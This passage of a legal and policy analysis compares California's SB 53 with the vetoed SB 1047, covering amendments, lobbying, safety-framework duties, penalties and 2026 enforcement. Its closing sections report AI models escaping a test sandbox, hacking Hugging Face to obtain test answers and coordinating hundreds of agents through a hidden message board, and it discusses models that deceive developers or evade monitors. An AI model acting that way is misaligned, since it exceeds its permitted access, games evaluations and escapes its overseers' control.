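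Another amendment would have required a developer to disclose whether it could shut down a model under its control during a critical incident. This was the closest SB 53 came to SB 1047's shutdown duty. The staff stressed that the bill did not require the ability itself, so a company that answered "no" would have complied. Even so, publishing that answer would have been awkward for a company selling its model to hospitals or banks. By 5 September, the list of subjects that developers had to cover no longer included this disclosure.

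### The concessions of September

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 1 on 29 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). Amendments on 2 September removed the audits, as the bill's successive digests, collected by CalMatters, show. A much larger rewrite came three days later. The Assembly then sent the bill back to the privacy committee, whose staff listed the changes that Wiener had accepted "to address opposition concerns". The table lists the most important changes.

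| Subject | Before the September amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
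| Theft of a model's weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Published | Summaries sent to Cal OES in confidence |
| Power to update which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The change to the incident definitions was short but important. Under the July text, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to tell the state within 15 days. Under the September text, it didn't have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when the state could do little about the theft. The rewrite also narrowed the rule on deceptive models, so that a developer had to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls only if the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

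Two of the changes made the bill stricter for the companies. The July text set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the September text lowered it to more than 50. The September text also gave a short list of duties to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, whereas the July amendments would have exempted any company below $100 million.

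New York's Legislature had recently passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act, which then allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the RAISE Act with SB 53 and called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. The RAISE Act was also mainly a disclosure bill, so Wiener's choice of a disclosure law did not by itself require SB 53's $1 million limit on fines.

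The privacy committee approved the rewritten bill 12 to 1 on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it the next day. On 13 September the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Wiener had made most of the concessions in the bill's last two weeks. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

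### What the companies wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the rewrite. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047's "precise tests" would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

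This poorly describes the vetoed bill, which let each developer design its own tests. In 2024 Anthropic had complained of nearly the opposite problem, that the bill's standard was open-ended. SB 53 is close to the law Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but that proposal also included liability after a catastrophe, which SB 53 lacks.

Anthropic also asked for developers to publish more detail about their tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The September rewrite had just simplified the disclosures and taken the power to make rules away from the Attorney General, so it is unlikely that Wiener made those two changes to please Anthropic.

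In a letter to the governor dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a parallel set of rules elsewhere. His two examples were the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had just said it would sign, and a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for abilities relevant to national security. The letter does not name SB 53.

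Lehane repeated OpenAI's sound point from 2024 that federal agencies have testing expertise that a state lacks, but his remedy went much further than that point. A company can agree to let federal staff test its models without publishing a safety plan or protecting whistleblowers, so signing such an agreement could have replaced most of what SB 53 required. The final bill adopted a small part of the idea: it lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

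OpenAI also argued for national rules. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" drawn from about 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Reuters, in remarks reprinted by Industry Insider — California, that the greatest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set for other states. This objection would apply to any state law on frontier models, so no concession could have met it. Press reports at the time also counted Meta among the companies lobbying against the bill. OpenAI later changed its approach. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had asked the state to add rules to the law.

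The trade associations split. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it "unless amended", and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". Their joint letter still asked for several changes:

- an exemption for models that outsiders had substantially modified
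- 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty
- fewer reports to Cal OES on risks from internal use, which they thought hackers might steal
- no special whistleblower rules for one industry

Wiener made none of these changes, as the bill was not amended after 5 September. The associations also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They had a point that filing a document late is a different offence from concealing a danger, but $1 million was the maximum, and the bill tied the amount to the severity of the violation.

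### Newsom's signature

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) he called his experts' report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that the bill built on it. He did not mention SB 1047 or explain why the new bill met his objections to the old one.

Much of Newsom's message concerns the federal government. He wrote that if Congress or a federal agency adopted national standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would have to align its law with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He did not mention the attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws, but a ban of the kind the House had passed would not have met his condition, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

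The veto message had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies subject to its penalties, those with revenue just above $500 million, and 0.005 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

### Where the law departs from the veto and the report

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. Its supporters could argue that a disclosure law costs companies less, so it matters less if the threshold catches a harmless model. That addresses Newsom's complaint about strict standards for basic functions, but not his warning about "a false sense of security", because people could mistake SB 53, like SB 1047, for protection against all dangerous models.

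SB 53 then adds a test based on company size, which the governor's experts had cautioned against. They warned that such a test can miss small firms, a concern that applies to SB 53 and that the trade associations quoted at length. They also warned that it can catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, but SB 53 avoids this problem because a company must also have trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

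They also used the experts' example of DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence against the revenue test. At the prices used in earlier examples, 10^26 operations would cost about $90 million, many times what DeepSeek reported for its final training run. The computing threshold would therefore have excluded DeepSeek's model even if SB 53 had no revenue test. The better example is a well-funded start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations before it has many customers. Such a company must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but not a safety framework.

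The experts had also advised lawmakers to make thresholds easy to update or replace. The July text let the Attorney General do this by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions every year, but only a new statute can change them. Newsom had argued in 2024 that regulation must keep pace with the technology, but SB 53 is less adaptable here than SB 1047, which would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds from 2027.

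Removing the audit requirement is harder to reconcile with the report. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirement had "aligned with the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation" and that the recent amendments had removed it. Under the final text, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. The rewrite also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, although the experts had suggested that lawmakers might extend it to them. The staff pointed out that this excluded the outside testers and auditors whom companies hire to look for dangers.

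Anthropic nevertheless wrote that SB 53 put the experts' "trust but verify" approach into practice through disclosure. The experts had written that transparency alone was insufficient, and the audits would have supplied much of the verification. When Newsom signed the bill, the group's three leaders were more careful, saying that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, as quoted by the Office of the Governor of California.

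### Why Wiener left out the duties

The prospect of a second veto best explains why SB 53 left out the duties. Wiener did not need a weaker bill to get it through the Legislature, since the Senate's final vote was 29 to 8 on SB 53 and 30 to 9 on SB 1047. But the governor had vetoed SB 1047, and his veto message left open whether he would accept a shutdown duty or a duty of care, so Wiener had reason to avoid both if he wanted the new bill signed.

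Wiener's remarks fit this explanation. In 2024 he complained of getting no input from the governor, but in 2025 he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The governor's office therefore took some part in the drafting, though his thanks do not show which changes it requested. Neither Wiener's statement nor the signing message mentions a threatened veto, so the explanation remains an inference.

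The expert report accounts for what Wiener added to SB 53 better than for what he left out. He told KQED that he had written the bill to match the group's findings, and the July disclosure duties follow them closely. But he had already left out the shutdown and care duties in February, before the group had published even a draft, and the final report did not advise against them. If he had been following only the report, he would also have had good reason to keep the audits.

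Industry lobbying clearly shaped the September text, since the committee's staff attributed the concessions to the opposition's concerns. KQED's story links to a Politico article whose headline includes the phrase "apparent input from OpenAI, others", though the headline doesn't show who asked for which change. SB 53 had no registered opponents when it first reached a committee, so lobbying against it cannot explain why the shutdown and reasonable-care duties were left out. The industry influenced that choice earlier, through its campaign against SB 1047, and the extent of its influence depends on how far the campaign persuaded Newsom to veto that bill.

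The threat of a federal ban probably mattered less. A ban on enforcing state laws about AI models would very likely have blocked SB 53's disclosure duties along with any shutdown duty, so a milder bill offered little protection. Wiener added the disclosure duties just after the United States Senate voted to remove the proposed ban, so he may have been waiting for the vote. But the expert report had come out three weeks before, which explains the timing equally well. The threat may still have encouraged Wiener and Newsom to choose a law that Congress would find hard to call extreme.

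Wiener showed little sign of thinking the original duties had been a mistake. In his 2025 statements he defended transparency without criticising SB 1047, and two of that bill's three sponsors worked with him again. In July he accepted yearly audits and the question about shutdown capability, both derived from SB 1047, and he dropped them only in the final weeks.

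## What SB 53 requires in place of the three duties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the text Newsom signed as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law keeps a version of SB 1047's written protocol, but it does not require developers to be able to shut down a model, and it mentions care only in its opening findings. Large developers still face penalties, mostly for breaking their own written commitments.

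### A framework in place of the protocol

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer approaches ten subjects. The table pairs each subject with the nearest provision of the vetoed bill.

| Subject the framework must describe | Nearest provision of SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Duty to consider guidance from reputable bodies |
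| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses them | Testing procedure that took reasonable care to detect unreasonable risk |
| Mitigations based on those assessments | Protections that satisfied the duty of reasonable care |
| Review of the assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Ban on use or release at an unreasonable risk |
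| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Yearly independent audit |
| Updates to the framework, and when a changed model needs new disclosures | Procedure for modifying the protocol |
| Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Duty to implement reasonable cybersecurity before training |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Shutdown capability, and the conditions for using it |
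| Internal governance | Senior staff responsible for compliance |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | Assessment before any use beyond testing |

Most entries in the right-hand column are things a developer would have had to do. On the same subjects, SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach, so a company that never lets outsiders assess its models could say so in its framework and still comply. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill this way in September 2025, writing that developers had to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks.

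The list sets a rough minimum. A developer can hardly describe how it bases mitigations on assessments it never makes, and it can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", so it could not leave out half the listed subjects. But the law doesn't set how good the assessments or mitigations have to be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The score measures how closely the statute matches an academic checklist, not how safe it makes anyone, but the result is consistent with the law's text.

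Some parts of SB 1047's protocol have no counterpart in SB 53. It does not require commitments specific enough for an outsider to check. A developer does not have to discuss what happens when other people fine-tune its published weights, because the cybersecurity subject covers only unreleased weights. The list of required subjects also does not mention models that help build other models, although a developer might discuss them under internal use.

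The duties can also begin later under SB 53. SB 1047 required a protocol before training started. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a newcomer has no duties under the law until it starts training one. The timing would differ little for established companies, which must already have a framework covering their frontier models when they begin training a new one.

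Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card, the document of test results that many developers already publish with a new model.

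After publishing these summaries, the developer can release the model even if its testers found it dangerous, as long as the framework allows this. The final law also omits a July 2025 clause that would have required the developer to publish its reasons for such a release. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, contrasts the law with New York's RAISE Act, which as passed in 2025 prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

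### A description of incident response in place of the shutdown capability

The framework topics closest to the old shutdown duty are the response to critical safety incidents and the management of internal use. A company could describe a shutdown procedure under either.

How useful that would be depends on the company's wording. If it promised that on-call staff would suspend all access within an hour of finding that a model had disabled its monitoring, it would have to do so, and that deadline would be more exact than SB 1047's "promptly". A promise to "take appropriate action" would also describe the company's response, but would commit it to almost nothing.

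The heading for critical safety incidents is also a poor place for a shutdown plan, because most such incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company could comply by describing what it does after someone has died, without explaining how it would handle warning signs.

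SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown duty on computing clusters, the only one that could have been used to shut down some stolen or published copies of a model.

SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Cal OES must let only staff who need to know see the summaries. The law requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers file, but not these summaries. The clause on passing reports to the governor, the Legislature or federal agencies does not cover the summaries either. An official who learned from a summary that a model kept evading its monitors could ask the company about it, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order the company to stop using the model.

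*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". Its evidence comes largely from the companies' own warnings in 2025 about biological threats and cyberattacks. This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, because some warnings were already public without a transparency law, and a further warning does not oblige a developer to act.

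### A finding in place of reasonable care

SB 53 opens with sixteen findings that give the Legislature's reasons for acting. In the last, the Legislature declares its intent to create more transparency, but adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care is another name for reasonable care, and making it proportional to risk resembles how courts weigh the burden of precautions against risk in negligence cases.

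The finding imposes no duty on developers because it sits outside the sections that bind them, and carelessness is not a violation for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a guide from the law firm Skadden, concludes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a developer must write about, assess and report. No clause forbids a developer to create such a risk, so a court would have no duty of care under SB 53 to enforce. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* therefore claims too much when it says the law's catastrophic-risk standard turns abstract debates into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

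Findings can still matter in court, because judges consult them when the binding text is unclear, and SB 53 requires judges to construe it liberally. The findings could also help someone suing under ordinary negligence law, where courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, so a developer sued over one of these would have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable.

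### How the law makes a company keep its word

Under Section 22757.15, a large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, even if nobody was hurt. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

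A large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law, which closes the gap in whistleblower protection that the governor's experts had noticed. SB 53's new protection covers staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, whether they report a breach of the framework or a serious danger that breaks no rule. Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its transparency chapter. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected if she reports a breach of the framework, but may not be if she reports a danger that the framework permits.

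Whistleblowers can sue to enforce these protections and recover their legal fees, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Attorney General will probably depend on whistleblowers, since the law doesn't require an auditor who could discover that a company has skipped a step.

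The rule on false statements is broader than its equivalent in SB 1047. The vetoed bill covered only statements about a developer's protocol that already violated some other state law. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement, in official filings or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A company would break the rule by posting online that its model could not help anyone make a weapon when it had test results showing otherwise. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The safest course for a nervous company is to say less, and a law meant to increase openness might have included more to prevent that.

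### How strong is a rule that a company writes for itself?

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, laboratories could face growing pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". SB 53 stops them from doing this secretly, but they can still do it openly because a developer may change its framework at any time. The developer must publish the new version and "a justification" within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no test for the justification, so a company could write only that its competitors release similar models.

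SB 1047 had the same 30-day limit, but a revised protocol would still have had to meet the duty of reasonable care, so a company could not have escaped a commitment just by deleting it.

The 30-day period also leaves it unclear which framework applies after a company changes its framework but before it publishes the change. Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release any model above a certain biological threshold without an outside review. On 1 March, its testers report that a new model has crossed the threshold. The company deletes the requirement on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 1 April. The company would argue that it complied with its framework as it stood on the day of release. The Attorney General would answer that the law requires developers to comply with their published framework, so the old one applied until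 the new one was public.

Given the statute's purpose, I think the Attorney General has the better argument, because a company's promise doesn't protect anyone if the company can cancel it in private.

The text does not settle the point, though. Either way, the company's transparency report of 3 March must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, so the company would have to reveal the change early or risk publishing something misleading.

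A subtler weakness is that SB 53 encourages vague promises, since only precise ones expose a company to a penalty. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework has good reason to replace "will" with "may" and "within one hour" with "promptly". Under SB 1047, a vague protocol would itself have broken the law, and a court would have counted a good one in the developer's favour. SB 53 offers no such reward. The pressure to be specific comes from readers, who can compare companies' frameworks and ask why one promises less than another.

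SB 53 also does not mention court orders, except to protect whistleblowers. The Attorney General might still get one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the office ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, generally including breaches of other statutes, though a company facing an order to keep a promise could usually remove the promise.

The rule therefore works well against companies that break their own commitments but poorly against companies that set low standards. It will have the most effect when a company has made a clear commitment, wants to skip it for one release, and would be embarrassed to withdraw it publicly.

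### What the law leaves to the courts

Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from lawsuits under other laws. Section 5(c) adds the statute's duties to those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies. The governor's experts had suggested that companies with open, verified practices might face fewer lawsuits, but the Legislature did not write that into the statute. The Legislature also barred cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, could not pass a shutdown ordinance.

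Victims can still sue for negligence, and an article on Lawfare, a law and national security website, argues that courts do not need a new statute to hear such claims. Courts have begun to hear them, and Ramakrishnan lists a series of suits over chatbots and self-harm, including several against OpenAI in California. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss one against Character Technologies. By January 2026, the company and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases. These suits concern harm to individual users and leave open the harder question of whether a developer owes anything to the victims of a criminal who used its model.

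The Legislature did change liability law in 2025 through a separate bill, Assembly Bill 316, which bars defendants in civil cases from using the argument that an AI system acted autonomously as their defence. If a model attacked a power company without human direction, for example, its developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. The bill does not prevent a developer from arguing that a human attacker was responsible.

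Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law suits frontier models better than product liability does, because it can cover risky internal use, stolen weights and open releases, where a company may not have sold anything. SB 53 does the least in these areas. He wants courts to go further and recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. SB 53 already makes a similar comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A judge inclined to accept his proposal could point to that definition as a sign that the Legislature found the comparison workable.

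### Could a framework show what reasonable care requires?

A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so a victim could ask the court to presume negligence, as California law allows when someone breaks a safety law. According to an article on Lawfare, courts may even treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a disclosure law, meant to inform the public rather than to prevent attacks. The victim could cite the finding on due care, and another that describes mandatory reporting as necessary for the "protection of the public". She would also have to show that the broken promise contributed to the harm. Both sides have a case, and the outcome may depend on which promise the developer broke, since a skipped test for biological dangers might have contributed to the harm but a late update to a web page would not have.

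A framework could also serve as ordinary evidence, without any presumption. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported cases in which courts considered technical standards. It found that compliance was almost never conclusive and that noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to prove a case. Courts treated companies' internal rules in much the same way. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a 2022 case against a Michigan utility, the court considered the company's internal standards relevant to negligence but not decisive. The sample was small and many of the cases involved older technologies such as industrial machinery, so the findings show how judges have tended to treat standards but don't predict how they will rule on AI.

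If those habits continue, a framework would be useful mainly for showing that a precaution was possible, as a rival's protocol could have done under SB 1047. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts hesitate to use a later standard to show what a company should have known earlier, although they may accept it as evidence that a safer design was feasible. So a precaution that every developer adopted in 2027 would not show that skipping it in 2026 was careless. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep a dated record of every revision to their protocols. SB 53 has no such rule, so a victim may have to work out which version applied.

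Lawyers might also argue that a company took on a duty by publishing its promises. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk. Victims of a biological attack will seldom have read or relied on a developer's framework.

One of SB 53's findings describes creating, using and publishing frameworks as an established "industry best practice" among the major companies. A start-up need not publish a framework, but if it had none and its model contributed to a disaster, the victims could cite this finding as evidence that careful developers had them.

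This gives companies another reason to promise little, since a future opponent could check their conduct against a detailed framework. Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that the risk is smaller than a cautious lawyer might fear, because a company would seldom lose a case solely for falling short of an ambitious internal rule.

### The two laws side by side

The entries for SB 1047 come from the final text that the California Legislature passed.

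| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (as signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or of large enough fine-tunes; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of foundation models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Trigger harm | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from specified causes, or comparably grave harm | Foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
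| Duties before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, protocol and other reasonable measures | None tied to the start of training |
| Bar on release | Yes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, unless the developer's own framework contains one |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
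| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. Its 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger is shorter than any deadline in SB 1047, although the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, rather than Cal OES. It has no cost threshold, so it will still cover models above 10^26 operations when computing gets cheaper. It also counts the computing used for original training together with that used for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and another 5 × 10^25 to refine is therefore a frontier model.

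Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes public information, but only if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This closes a gap in SB 1047, whose exclusion would have widened as capable small models spread. However, the harm must come from a single incident, which would leave out a long series of smaller thefts.

### What a violation would cost

Suppose a large company spends $400 million on computing to train a model and promises in its published plan to get an outside test for biological dangers before release. The table compares the state's penalties in four situations. In any of them, people who were hurt could sue for negligence.

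| What happens | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips the test, and no harm or imminent threat follows | No penalty, but a court order is possible | Up to $1 million |
| It skips the test, and somebody is hurt as a result | Up to $40 million for a first violation, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
| It does the same with its next $400 million model, and somebody else is hurt | Up to $120 million, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
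| It writes a careless plan and follows it, and a disaster results | Up to $40 million for a first violation, plus damages | No penalty |

The gap in penalties is widest after a disaster, when SB 1047's maximum for a first violation is 40 times SB 53's. The company could owe $3 million for three violations of SB 53 if it skipped the test, claimed in its transparency report to have done it, and failed to report the resulting incident. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so the Attorney General might argue for a higher count, such as one per release.

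Before a disaster, the expected penalties under the two laws are closer than their ceilings suggest. If skipping a test creates a 2 percent chance of harm, SB 1047's $40 million ceiling amounts to an average cost of $800,000. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would cost the company more if it were certain to pay, but if the state has a one in two chance of finding the violation, the average falls to $500,000. Neither amount would give a company enough financial reason to spend $15 million on testing and delay, the cost of the precaution in the earlier negligence example. To make companies take such precautions, SB 1047 relied on damages and court orders, whereas SB 53 leaves damages to private lawsuits.

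A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue that trained the same model with investors' money would have faced the same ceilings, because SB 1047 had no revenue test. The maximum penalty would have been $40 million for a first violation, or 80 percent of a year's revenue, and $120 million for a later one. A court could have set a lower figure, but even a fraction of the maximum might have ruined the company.

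Under SB 53, the start-up must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not need a framework. The $1 million penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to "a large frontier developer", so the Attorney General cannot collect it from the start-up, even if the start-up lies about the danger of its model or conceals an incident in which people died. An employee could sue if the start-up punished them for speaking up, and the Attorney General could try to bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

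The start-up's status would change if a large company controlled it, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Otherwise, its status would depend on its own revenue in the previous calendar year. If that revenue rose from $50 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027, the start-up would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Throughout 2027, it could sell one of the most powerful models in the world without publishing a safety framework.

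## SB 53 in force: compliance, incidents and new bills in 2026

SB 53 gives no state agency the job of checking whether developers follow their frameworks. In the law's first year, that work fell to watchdog groups, journalists and any employees willing to speak up. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

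The large companies published safety frameworks. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk and requires extra safeguards for riskier ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its framework.

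### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued this level triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

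OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had not found long-range autonomy in its tests, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had defended SB 1047 for its sponsors, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

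If reaching the "high" level was enough to require the safeguards under the framework, OpenAI broke the law even if it honestly misread its own document. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute is only about whether the stand-in tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no standard for tests.

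The explanation in the safety report does not settle the matter. Restating what the framework already meant would add nothing, and materially changing its meaning would have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI therefore had to argue that the framework's wording was unclear but had always meant what the company now said it meant. That is possible, but it is an uncomfortable position for the company that wrote the document. Under SB 1047, the lack of clarity would itself have been a problem, because a protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check.

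Nolan reported that the penalties could reach millions of dollars, which would require more than one violation, at $1 million each. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No outcome was public by mid-November. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

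### A promise to pause

Besides promising tests and safeguards, some developers had pledged to stop developing more powerful models if they could not make them safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known such pledge until the company removed it in February 2026. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

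The Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, rates nine AI companies twice a year. Its latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Anthropic's rewrite shows how far SB 53 binds a company. Even if the old pledge had been part of the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow, the company could have deleted it under the 30-day rule, with no more justification than that its competitors would not pause. It would have broken the law only if it had kept the pledge on its website and ignored it.

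The pledge may not have had even that much protection. SB 53 binds a company to its frontier AI framework, which Anthropic had written as a separate document. A company with two documents can put its firmest promises in the one the state cannot enforce, though SB 53 prohibits false statements about either.

SB 1047 would have constrained the rewrite more. Without Anthropic's pledge to pause the training of a dangerous model, its protocol would still have had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and the company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk just because a rival was about to. But the Legislature removed the clause on refraining from training in June 2024, and after that the bill did not clearly require such a pause.

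### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was meant to have no open access to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out of the environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test.

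Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, and disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each working on a task) had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 had joined the attack. The harm was limited, and nobody was physically injured.

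OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. Its August technical report described earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

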